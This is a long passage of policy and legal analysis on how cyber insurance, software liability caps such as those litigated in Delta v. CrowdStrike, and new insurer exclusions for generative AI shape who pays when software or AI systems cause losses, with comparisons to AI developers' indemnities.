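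Ransomware cost insurers little until 2019. Early attackers sent the same small demand to thousands of people, but later groups broke into companies, looked up their revenue and based their demands on it. The average ransom payment in cases handled by one professional negotiator rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13m in the second quarter of 2025 (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, 2025). Among clients of the insurance broker Aon, ransomware claims rose by 323 per cent between early 2019 and the end of 2021. In 2021 the insurer CNA Financial paid its attackers $40m.

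MacColl and colleagues report that many of the largest American insurers lost money on cyber cover in 2020 and 2021. Insurers raised prices, cut the amounts they would pay for ransomware and asked far more questions. According to the broker Marsh's quarterly price index, cyber cover in the United States cost 130 per cent more at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. Increases slowed during 2022, and prices began to fall in 2023. By 2025 Marsh was recording annual falls of 6 or 7 per cent worldwide.

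Prices started to fall in 2023, the same year that ransom payments more than doubled, so the fall does not prove that the new security demands worked. The blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis put total payments at $766m in 2021, $457m in 2022 and $1.1bn in 2023. Insured companies may have suffered less than uninsured ones in 2023, or insurers may have gone back to competing for customers.

### How insurers check on customers

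MacColl and colleagues did their interviews between September 2021 and February 2022, when insurers were at their strictest. By then nearly every applicant for ransomware cover needed off-site backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Very small firms were the main exception. Insurers also commonly asked for software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion, email filters and regular patching of known software flaws.

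| Method | How insurers use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Asks about logins, backups, patching and monitoring, with extra questions on ransomware | Insurers can't verify many of the answers |
| Outside scan | Searches the customer's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses | Gives false alarms and can't see inside the network |
| Sublimit | Pays less for ransomware than for other losses | Limits the insurer's loss without fixing anything |
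| Deadline | Makes cover depend on a precaution being in place within 30 or 60 days | Somebody has to check afterwards |
| Refusal or non-renewal | Turns away applicants and customers with poor security | A rival may accept them |
| Cancellation for a false answer | Treats the policy as if it had never existed | Usually comes after the attack |

Insurers' checks work best on weaknesses that both the insurer and the applicant can see. One insurer turned down any new applicant if a scan showed an open remote desktop port, which can let an outsider take control of a company computer. If the applicant closed the port, the insurer offered a policy. The demand was specific, and the insurer could verify the fix without visiting.

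Most requirements are harder to confirm, because a scan from outside can't show whether an administrator inside the network needs a second proof of identity or whether the backups work. Insurers mostly have to rely on what the customer tells them.

Insurers also had less influence once they had sold the policy. Some kept scanning customers' systems during the year and warned them about new weaknesses, but customers could mostly ignore the warnings, at least until renewal. A few insurers went further, such as Chubb, which added a clause under which a customer that is slow to patch a flaw bears more of any resulting loss. Several others told the RUSI researchers that they put keeping clients and winning market share first.

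Insurance brokers earn commission only if the client gets a policy, so they also began checking clients' security before approaching insurers, and some helped clients set up multi-factor authentication.

### A false answer about logins

International Control Services (ICS) made electronics in Decatur, Illinois, and had about 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In March 2022 it applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. Its chief executive and a person responsible for network security signed a statement that ICS used multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access, meaning access to the accounts with the most control over its systems. Hackers had attacked ICS with ransomware in December 2020 after obtaining an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about that attack and said it had since improved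 its security.

The policy, which the law firm Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1m, began on April 4. Ransomware hit ICS again in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not on the server, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

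On July 6 Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which would cancel it from the first day, and to declare that Travelers had no duty to defend ICS or pay any claim (Health-ISAC, 2022). On August 26 the two companies agreed that "no insurance coverage shall be available to any person or entity" under the policy, and each paid its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court entered an order to that effect on August 30. Because the companies had agreed to it, no judge decided whether the answer was false or whether Travelers would have refused to insure ICS had it known the truth.

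Travelers did its checking after the claim, which is much cheaper than inspecting every applicant. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like ICS, and ransomware hits 20 of them each year. Inspecting every customer at $5,000 each would cost $5m, while investigating the 20 victims at $20,000 each would cost $400,000. The insurer relies on the threat of cancellation to deter the other customers from lying. A customer with a $1m policy and a 2 per cent chance of an attack that uses up the whole policy would lose $20,000 a year in expected cover by lying, so it would do better to install a login safeguard that costs $10,000.

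That reasoning works only if the customer knows its answer is false. One risk adviser told the RUSI researchers that "Have you got MFA?" (multi-factor authentication) is not a yes-or-no question, because a company may use it in only some places. A chief executive who knew that the firewall required a second code might have signed in good faith. In Illinois an insurer can cancel a policy over a false answer that materially affected the risk, even if the applicant didn't mean to deceive. The threat of cancellation doesn't make such an applicant more careful, though a follow-up question in March might have done so.

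Cancellation can also hurt outsiders. If the May attack had exposed data belonging to ICS's customers, they could still have sued ICS, but the $1m would no longer have been available to pay them. Microsoft's copyright commitment carries a similar risk, since a deployer may not learn that it failed to meet the conditions until it makes a claim.

Bortnick and Meer, in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, advise insurers to ask for more detail and to use scans and test attacks before they sell a policy. They also suggest having technical staff help answer the questions, because an average chief executive may not fully understand them. Both suggestions would catch honest mistakes earlier, but a small customer may not want to pay for them.

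### Whether the required security prevents claims

Insurers think their security requirements reduce ransomware. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that ten measures would stop 80 to 90 per cent of it. Another described scanning all its customers in 2021, when a serious flaw appeared in Microsoft's Exchange email software. It found 750 vulnerable companies, called and emailed them, and got the number down to five or six within a couple of weeks. But the insurer had no comparison group, and many of the 750 would probably have fixed such a widely publicised flaw anyway.

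Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared customers' questionnaire answers with their claims in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Companies without multi-factor authentication across all sensitive data, remote logins and administrator accounts were about 1.4 times as likely to suffer a successful attack as companies that had it. For automated tools that enforce secure settings, the difference was more than fivefold. But careful companies tend to do many things well, so these figures can't show how much any one measure achieved. They also depend on customers' own answers, which can be very wrong, as the ICS case shows.

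The best independent evidence concerns backups. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, covers 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, drawn from Dutch police records and a company that helps victims recover. Eleven per cent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid the ransom, compared with 27 per cent of those with no backups. In an analysis of 382 of the attacks, the odds of paying were about 96 per cent lower for victims with fully recoverable backups, after adjustment for revenue, insurance, data theft and other differences.

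This supports insurers' insistence on backups, although backups helped only if they still worked after the attack. Of the victims whose backups were unusable, 58 per cent paid the ransom, twice the rate among victims who had none. A questionnaire that covers only whether a company has backups therefore omits the important question of whether they would still work after an attack. We also can't tell from the Dutch data whether any precaution prevents attacks, because it includes only companies that criminals had already attacked successfully.

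Nobody has yet established how much insurers' demands reduce ransomware overall, as MacColl and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the demands broadly match official British and American advice, which makes some benefit likely. The effect is hard to measure partly because insurers learn too little from each attack. Lawyers usually run the response, and they discourage formal reports that could help somebody sue the victim. Insurers could estimate the effect better from their own records by comparing customers that renewed just before a new requirement took effect with those that renewed just after.

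### Whether insured victims pay larger ransoms

Moral hazard can also arise after the break-in, because a victim spending an insurer's money has less reason to haggle. The raw Dutch figures appear to strongly support this. Of the insured victims, 44 per cent paid the ransom, compared with 24 per cent of the uninsured. Among those who paid, the average payment was €708,105 for insured victims and €133,016 for uninsured ones.

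But companies that buy insurance differ from companies that don't, which can distort raw comparisons. In the same data, victims who paid despite having fully recoverable backups paid €1.5m on average, about 30 times as much as victims without backups. This is probably because companies with valuable data keep better backups and criminals charge them more, not because backups lead to larger ransoms. After adjustment, backups had no clear effect on the size of the ransom.

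Meurs and colleagues modelled ransom payment in two steps, first whether a victim pays and then how much. Insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid, but among those who did, insured victims paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured ones.

Insurance may still not explain all of that gap. The model accounts for revenue but not for the value of the stolen or locked files. Only 33 insured victims paid, and one person classified all the cases because the police data was sensitive. The same researchers' 2025 study found that insured victims received smaller discounts, but it used the same 481 attacks, so it isn't independent confirmation.

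Criminals' behaviour makes it more plausible that insurance raises ransoms. A leaked manual from the Conti ransomware group told its members to search victims' files for words such as "insurance", "policy" and "underwriting". The security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that a stolen policy severely limited the negotiators' options. A criminal who has read the policy knows how much the insurer will pay. MacColl and colleagues accept that this probably raises some ransoms, but they found that criminals set their prices mainly by the victim's revenue, and they saw no firm evidence that criminals regularly seek out insured companies. Insurance therefore probably raises ransoms, but the size of the increase is uncertain and could be well below 2.8 times.

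Kidnap insurers hold ransoms down by keeping policies secret and using experienced negotiators who bargain slowly. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares their approach with ransomware cover. Cyber insurers had less reason to be patient, because a slow negotiation can cost more than it saves. In 2016 a public utility in Lansing, Michigan, paid a $25,000 ransom, but the attack cost it about $2.4m in total.

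AI indemnities are public, unlike secret kidnap policies. A novelist's lawyer can read on Microsoft's website that the company may pay for a small deployer's copying, and might ask for a larger settlement. The fraudster who deceived the retired teacher had no reason to care who would cover the loss, because the money came from her.

### Insurers as private regulators

Law professors disagree about how much insurers can do to make people careful. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes control risky behaviour better than governments, because insurers collect information from many claims, can charge careless customers more or refuse them, and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that preventing losses is often not in insurers' interest.

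The cyber market before 2020 fits the sceptics' view well. If an insurer spends $3,000 helping a customer secure its network, and this cuts expected claims by $1,000 a year, the customer must stay three years for the insurer to break even. But cyber policies usually last one year, and at the first renewal a rival that spent nothing can offer the customer, now safer, a lower price. It is simpler for the insurer to raise everyone's premium than to pay for better security.

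Once ransomware losses became too large to absorb, insurers made multi-factor authentication close to compulsory for their customers within about a year, without a new law. Supporters of Ben-Shahar and Logue can cite this in their favor. Insurers can also enforce their rules directly, because a company that wants the policy has to comply.

Abraham and Schwarcz's side can fairly point out that insurers acted only after heavy losses, when customers had few alternatives. Prices have since fallen, so applicants who dislike the questions can shop around again. Even during the strict period, some underwriters suspected that the multi-factor authentication rule wouldn't outlast it. Insurers also mostly enforced precautions that government agencies already recommended, so their success is better evidence that they can enforce a standard than that they can devise one.

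Interviews also give a mixed picture of insurers' influence. Shauhin Talesh, a law professor, attended industry conferences, interviewed people there and studied insurers' manuals for *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance* (2018). Talesh concluded that insurers had become "compliance managers", who helped companies follow privacy law as well as paying for their losses. But Bryan Cunningham and Talesh found in 2021 that customers tended not to use insurers' preventive services and mostly wanted help after a break-in.

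The RUSI team was more hopeful, concluding that cyber insurance had become much better at encouraging precautions since 2021. All ten underwriters and all five brokers it interviewed said that insurers now gave security much more weight when choosing customers. However, 30 of the 65 interviewees worked in the insurance industry and only seven came from organisations that buy insurance. The interviews are good evidence of what insurers demanded but weaker evidence of how customers responded, and they can't show what customers would have done without the demands.

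Insurers' influence is also limited because many companies have no cyber policy. A British government survey in 2023 found that only 7 per cent of businesses had a dedicated one. Insurers can't make demands of companies that never apply, and those may include the least careful ones. MacColl and colleagues conclude that insurance is no substitute for laws setting minimum standards.

### Which of these conditions an AI indemnity has

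Insurers policed policyholders most effectively when they had many similar claims to learn from, could check precautions, and could change the terms at each annual renewal. Developers that indemnify deployers have some of these advantages.

| Condition | Cyber insurance | A developer's AI indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar claims | Yes, once ransomware spread | Not yet visible for copyright; fraud is outside the indemnity |
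| Checkable precautions | Partly, through scans and questionnaires | Yes for filters on the developer's servers, no for the deployer's own checks |
| Regular chance to change terms | Yes, usually every year | Yes, though existing customers may keep their terms for a time |

A developer is better placed than a cyber insurer to check precautions. An insurer scanning ICS from outside couldn't see how its administrators logged in, but a developer that hosts its own model can look up a deployer's filter settings every day, without asking a chief executive to sign a form about them. For precautions that the deployer's own staff take, the developer would have to rely on questionnaires, with all their problems.

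A developer could also act much sooner than an insurer. If it noticed that a deployer had switched off the jailbreak filter, it could send a warning the same day and withdraw cover only if the deployer ignored it. That would be fairer than the treatment ICS received, and it would prevent more harm, because the deployer would learn of the problem before an attack. But developers have a reason to stay silent, since they don't have to pay the claims of a deployer that unknowingly fails a condition.

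The small number of claims is a bigger obstacle. Insurers learned slowly which precautions mattered, even with claims from thousands of attacks. Copyright claims against deployers are rarer and take years to resolve. Developers see many attempted frauds in their traffic but often don't find out which ones succeeded, because victims complain to the deployer, a bank or the police. A developer that wanted to set sensible conditions for fraud cover would need deployers to report losses to it.

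Insurers had known for years that many customers had poor security, but they tolerated it while the business was profitable. They started checking after they had to pay for ransomware attacks. A developer whose customers indemnify it against fraud claims may never have to pay, and so may never have the same reason to start checking.

Insurers could apply the pressure instead by asking deployers about their chatbots, as they learned to ask about login security. But *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to ask how well its customers manage it.

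## CrowdStrike, Delta and the limits on software liability

Cyber insurers came to expect their customers to run software that monitors computers for intruders. CrowdStrike sells such software, and on July 19, 2024, its faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines puts its loss at about $500m. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta limits its liability to less than $10m, and most software vendors could make a similar argument under their own contracts.

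### Why vendors rarely pay for faulty software

A company that buys software usually gets a licence on terms the vendor wrote. In its standard terms, CrowdStrike promises that a product will work substantially as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is a repair or workaround, or else the end of the licence and a refund for the unused months. CrowdStrike disclaims every other warranty. It also warns that its products are not fault-tolerant and are not for air traffic control, life support or other uses where a failure could kill somebody.

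The same terms exclude lost profits, lost revenue and other indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the subscription fees. The exclusion can matter more than the cap. If a shop's till software fails for a day, the shop might pay a technician $500 and lose $20,000 in sales, but it could not claim for the lost sales under these terms.

Courts have generally enforced such terms between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), a bug in Timberline's program had made a building contractor's bid $1.95m too low. Timberline had already sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Supreme Court of Washington still held the contractor to the licence, which limited damages to the licence fee. Such terms have changed little since. In a recent dispute, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware described a contract for another company's software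 that also excludes indirect losses and limits most other damages to the fees.

A customer might try to get around the contract by suing for negligence, which doesn't require one. Many US states block this with the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from using negligence claims to recover purely financial losses. A bakery owner can sue a boiler maker for negligence if a faulty boiler burns down the bakery, but has only the contract if the boiler stops heating and the bakery loses a week's sales. The rule favors software vendors because software faults mostly cause financial losses rather than injury or property damage. It could also hinder the retired teacher, who lost only money, though states differ on how it applies when the parties have no contract.

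### The update and the cancelled flights

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a crash brings down the whole computer. CrowdStrike frequently sends it small data files so it can recognise new kinds of attack. According to Delta Air Lines' (2024) complaint, filed in Georgia, Falcon's certified code had 20 fields for this data and the July file used a 21st. Falcon tried to read memory it was not allowed to read, and Windows crashed. Many machines loaded the file again when they restarted and crashed again, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

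CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Delta had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand, and the system that tracked its crews failed. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimated that it lost $550m in revenue and extra costs and saved $50m on fuel, according to *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025).

Delta says it had switched off automatic updates to control changes to its systems, and that the July file was installed anyway. If so, Delta had taken the obvious precaution and CrowdStrike's product bypassed it.

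CrowdStrike blames Delta for much of the loss. In a letter reported by Fortune (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster. Jones notes in The Register that American and United were close to normal within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike says that Delta had outdated systems and turned down its help. Delta answers that the help came too late.

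### How gross negligence defeats a cap

Delta had negotiated its own contract, which took effect on June 30, 2022. Section 9.1 capped each side's liability at twice the fees for the subscription term, and section 9.2 excluded indirect losses, including lost revenue, according to the Wikipedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. Neither limit applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Carlinsky puts the cap in the "single-digit millions", which implies that Delta paid less than $5m for the term and, under the cap, would recover less than 2 per cent of its loss.

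Delta therefore needs to prove something worse than an ordinary mistake. In its complaint, it accuses CrowdStrike of breaching the contract intentionally or in a way that was "no less than grossly negligent", wording that closely matches the exceptions. Delta defines gross negligence as failing to take even the care that "persons of common sense, however inattentive they may be" would take. It mainly alleges that CrowdStrike did not test the file on a single computer, sent it to nearly everyone at once and had no way to undo the damage.

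The table shows roughly what is at stake, using Delta's figure for its loss.

| What the court finds | Most that Delta could recover |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike did nothing wrong | $0 |
| CrowdStrike was careless | Less than $10m |
| CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, but Delta's own systems caused two-fifths of the loss | $300m |
| CrowdStrike was grossly negligent and caused the whole loss | $500m |

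The exception to the cap matters far more to CrowdStrike than the cap's size. A 2 per cent chance of a $500m judgment has an expected cost of $10m. Doubling the cap would add less than that to the most CrowdStrike could owe for ordinary carelessness.

But few customers can afford to rely on the exception. Lawyers told TechTarget that proving gross negligence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not millions. That is worth spending to recover $500m, but not to recover the furniture shop's loss. Small customers may not have the exception at all. The liability clause in CrowdStrike's standard terms doesn't include one, although some customers have different terms. Some American courts refuse to enforce a cap against gross negligence even if the contract has no exception, but a small customer would have to pay to make that argument too.

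### What the Georgia court allowed

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on October 25, 2024. The same day, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to declare that its liability was limited and that it had not been grossly negligent, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. In December, CrowdStrike asked the Georgia court to dismiss Delta's suit, arguing that Georgia law doesn't let a customer turn a breach of contract into a tort claim, according to NBC Philadelphia.

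On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let the gross negligence claim go ahead. She relied on Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". She also allowed a claim for computer trespass, because Delta had opted out of automatic updates and could therefore argue that CrowdStrike knowingly entered its systems without permission. If Delta proves that, it might also establish wilful misconduct, the contract's other exception.

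Reports differ about Delta's fraud claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes it as dismissed outright, but Stempel reports the survival of a narrower version about a promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. Stempel's account fits better with Ellerbe's comment, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, that the claim was "more limited" than the one Delta had alleged.

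Ellerbe was less sympathetic to Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule if they had wanted to. Transportation Today takes this as a sign that Delta will get only a few million dollars, and Carlinsky expects the same. That seems premature, because the contract removes the limits if Delta proves gross negligence, and Ellerbe has let Delta try to prove it. But her ruling is only weak evidence that Delta will win, because a Georgia judge can't dismiss a claim at this stage without being certain that it must fail.

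When CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026, more than a year and a half after the outage, the case was still in discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence (CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*). So no court had decided whether sending out an untested update is gross negligence.

CrowdStrike has done better against people who never signed its contract. Airline passengers sued it for negligence, but a Texas federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal law overrides state claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). Passengers can still pursue some claims against Delta, according to Caulder's *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026). Delta is in much the same position as an AI deployer, facing claims from outsiders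 over a fault in its supplier's product. CrowdStrike's investors also sued it and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026).

### What changed CrowdStrike's behaviour

CrowdStrike published an analysis of the failure on August 6, 2024, eighteen days after the outage. Delta's complaint quotes the changes it announced:

- New detection files go to a small test group first, which engineers call canary testing.
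- Files that pass go out in stages, with a pause after each stage to check for crashes, and CrowdStrike withdraws any that cause trouble.
- Customers can choose where and when these files are installed.
- Customers can subscribe to notes describing what is in each one.

As an example of staged release, Delta's complaint describes sending an update to 1 per cent, then 10 per cent, then everyone. If the July file had gone first to a random 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000, and Delta would have had to reset about 400 servers instead of 40,000.

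CrowdStrike also gave customers what it calls commitment packages, and offered some of them settlements small enough for its insurance to cover in full. It recorded other expenses from the outage, after insurance, of $60.1m in the year to January 2025 and $117.7m in the next. The total of about $178m is at least eighteen times the most it thinks it could owe Delta.

The share price fell 44 per cent, according to TechBullion. For a company worth $50bn, a fall of 1 per cent costs shareholders $500m, as much as Delta's whole claim. But the loss didn't last, and 24/7 Wall St. valued the company at about $235bn in November 2026. Delta was still using Falcon in 2025 while suing over it. CrowdStrike (2026) described its own customer retention as strong, though this is weak evidence without a renewal rate. The company added 58 per cent more recurring revenue in its latest quarter than a year earlier,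 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

Concern for its reputation seems to explain CrowdStrike's changes better than fear of lawsuits. Its contracts limited most customers to small claims, and its new safeguards went to everyone, including customers with no thought of suing. Rivals were also using the outage against it. On July 30 the chief executive of SentinelOne, a competitor, said that gradual release and customer control were basic requirements. Fear of lawsuits could still have played a part, since investors, passengers and Delta's lawyers had all written to CrowdStrike or sued it by August 6. Some of the fall in its share price may also have reflected investors' fear of damages.

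CrowdStrike was also unusually open about its failure, and probably said much more than its litigators would have advised. It admitted in writing that it should have released the file in stages, and its president went to a hackers' conference to collect an award for "Most Epic Fail". Both helped to win back customers' trust, but Delta used both against it in court.

Concern for its reputation had not made CrowdStrike careful enough beforehand, though. Delta pointed out in its complaint that CrowdStrike's chief executive was chief technology officer at the antivirus company McAfee in 2010, when one of its updates crashed Windows computers around the world. A CrowdStrike update had also caused similar trouble on Linux computers a few months before July 2024. Neither episode led CrowdStrike to release these files in stages. Customers may punish a vendor after a public disaster, but they can't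 easily see when a missing test makes one likely.

### How far this applies to AI misuse

A mistake, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage. Delta is suing mainly over its own losses, so the dispute is about a liability cap rather than an indemnity. The public also knew within hours whose product had failed. A fraud committed through a deployer's chatbot is likely to bring the developer much less publicity, and a victim who isn't a customer can't punish the developer by switching to a rival. Reputation should therefore give AI developers less reason to be careful about fraud than it gave CrowdStrike to be careful about updates.

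The effect of the cap carries over better. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $100,000 a year, and a bad update would cost each of them $5m. Staged release costs the vendor $3m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a bad update from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which saves customers an expected $45m a year. If the contracts cap liability at twice the annual fees, the vendor can owe at most $200m. Staged release then saves the vendor an expected $1.8m a year, which is less than it costs, so the vendor doesn't adopt it.

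If a court would treat skipping the stages as gross negligence, a vendor that skips them loses its cap and faces an expected bill of $50m a year, or $10m if it has only $1bn to lose. Either is more than the $3m cost of staging, so it releases in stages. The exception makes the cap conditional on basic care, much as Microsoft makes its copyright cover conditional on filters. But it doesn't encourage precautions beyond the basics. A vendor that runs a quick test keeps its cap, even if a thorough test would have been well worth the money to its customers.

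OpenAI's cap has this exception, but Anthropic's doesn't. If a developer released a model with no fraud filter, an OpenAI customer could try to recover more than a year's fees, while an Anthropic customer would first have to persuade a tribunal that the cap is unenforceable.

The gross negligence exception also encourages testing, because a developer that tested its filter but missed a new trick has a good defense. But the judge's reasoning in the Meta insurance case could make the records of that test count against the developer.

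CrowdStrike does cover some harm done by attackers. Customers of Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike's staff manage the customer's security, get a limited warranty that pays certain costs of a breach if they meet its conditions. CrowdStrike has bought insurance against these payments, and it reported in March 2026 that its warranties and indemnities had cost it nothing material. So a vendor will take on some of the risk of other people's crimes when it controls the precautions and an insurer shares the loss. AI developers control some of the precautions against fraud, but their standard terms offer no equivalent warranty.

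### Should software vendors owe more?

Defenders of low liability argue first that it keeps software cheap. If a vendor were fully liable and had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a customer a $500m loss, it would have to charge that customer $5m a year to cover the risk. Delta seems to have paid less than that for its whole subscription term. Customers with little to lose might also have to pay more if the vendor couldn't tell them apart from airlines.

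They also argue that a vendor can't predict how customers will use its product. The outage supports this, since airlines that received the same faulty file had very different losses, partly because of their own systems and choices. A customer also knows better than its vendor what a day without computers would cost, so it can arrange backups and buy insurance.

But insurance is only a partial answer. Southwest Airlines had cyber insurance when a computer failure disrupted the travel of about 475,000 customers. One of its insurers, Liberty, refused to pay its $10m share, which applied only to losses above $50m. Crowell & Moring reports that a court sided with Southwest on a key issue in January 2026, two years after an appeal court revived the claim. An insurer that pays a customer's claim also generally can't recover more from the vendor than the customer could, so the vendor's liability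 cap applies to the insurer too.

The case for more liability rests mostly on who could have prevented the harm. If Delta's account is right, CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage by testing the file on one computer, and its customers had no way of blocking it. Standard terms can also discourage customers from being careful. CrowdStrike's warranty doesn't cover faults that arise because the customer failed to install an update, so a customer that holds updates back to test them bears the risk of any fault the delay causes.

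Liability might also raise prices less than the $5m figure suggests, because a vendor that had to pay for the damage would have good reason to release updates in stages, which could remove most of the risk. If that confined a bad update to 1 per cent of a customer's machines and the loss fell in proportion, the expected cost would drop from $5m to $50,000 a year. The loss might fall by somewhat less, because even a few hundred crashed servers could include critical ones.

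In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration proposed making vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and shielding those that followed secure development practices from liability. The proposal would have given every customer something like Delta's exception without having to negotiate for it, and with a lower threshold than gross negligence. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office.

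## How insurers are excluding and covering AI

Without a law of that kind, contracts mostly determine which company owes the money, and insurance often determines whether that company can pay. A developer that promises to cover copyright claims pays from its own funds and any insurance it has managed to buy. A small deployer that promises to indemnify the developer usually has little to pay with besides its business insurance, and during 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude AI from those policies.

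### The new exclusions

Few liability policies written before 2026 mention AI. If a chatbot's advice hurt somebody, the insurer generally had to pay because no clause excluded the claim. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had never included in their premiums. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and then selling separate cyber policies.

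The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it introduced optional endorsements (pages that change a standard policy) that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of three of them.

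| Endorsement | Bodily injury and property damage | Defamation and other "personal and advertising injury" |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08, for cover on products and finished work | Excluded | Not affected |

In the case of the garden centre whose chatbot told a man how to make the gas he used on a neighbour, the insurer would probably have to defend the centre under an ordinary policy. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer would not have to, because this exclusion works like the assault exclusion in a nightclub's policy. With CG 40 48 instead, the centre would still be covered for the neighbour's injuries and would lose cover only for claims such as the chatbot defaming a rival.

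None of the three makes a difference to the retired teacher, because general liability policies don't pay for purely financial losses anyway. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through errors and omissions (professional liability) policies, which a deployer worried about fraud would need.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further than ISO. Its proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and to goods and services that merely contain it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report points out that a claimant only has to allege AI involvement, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. A victim's lawyer has good reason to allege it, because that is how to bring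 the developer into the case. The deployer could then lose its insurance cover, much as Meta lost its insurer-funded defence over an allegation of deliberate design.

### What "arising out of" might mean

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Lyons expects disputes over how far the new exclusions reach. The word "responses" is one obvious source of disagreement. To illustrate insurers' concerns, Lyons describes a badly adjusted vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective parts. The system doesn't produce text or images, but it learned from data and responds to each part with a pass or a fail. If those results count as "responses" under the definition, the exclusions cover much more than chatbots.

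It is also unclear how closely AI must be linked to a loss for an exclusion to apply. For example, a caterer might ask a chatbot for a nut-free menu, and the chef might then change two of the dishes before a guest has an allergic reaction to a sauce that the supplier labelled wrongly. Some courts treat "arising out of" as needing only a loose causal connection, which may leave the caterer without cover. Others would follow the Merck case and read the exclusion narrowly. In a claim over a nightclub stabbing, nobody doubts that the stabbing happened, but the caterer and its insurer might not even agree on whether the chatbot contributed.

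John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs the Marsh Risk business, said that AI is often a new version of an old risk, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has an interest here because it makes its money by arranging cover, but Studer's argument still seems right. If staff use an AI assistant for half of their emails, an exclusion triggered by AI removes cover more or less at random. It also discourages the company from recording which tools its staff used, and those records would help after an accident.

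### How far the exclusions had spread

Insurers have gained permission to exclude AI-related damages faster than they have used it. The Information reported on April 23, 2026, that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests for such exclusions from subsidiaries of large insurers. According to CSIS, companies including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG have filed requests, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion and only wanted the option.

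In August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, and no replacement was available from admitted insurers, which are licensed by state regulators (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By September, ISO's exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, according to the title of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). This is a small share, since the United States has millions of businesses. Brokers that month faced a market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

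Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings probably meant insurers would adopt the exclusions soon. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

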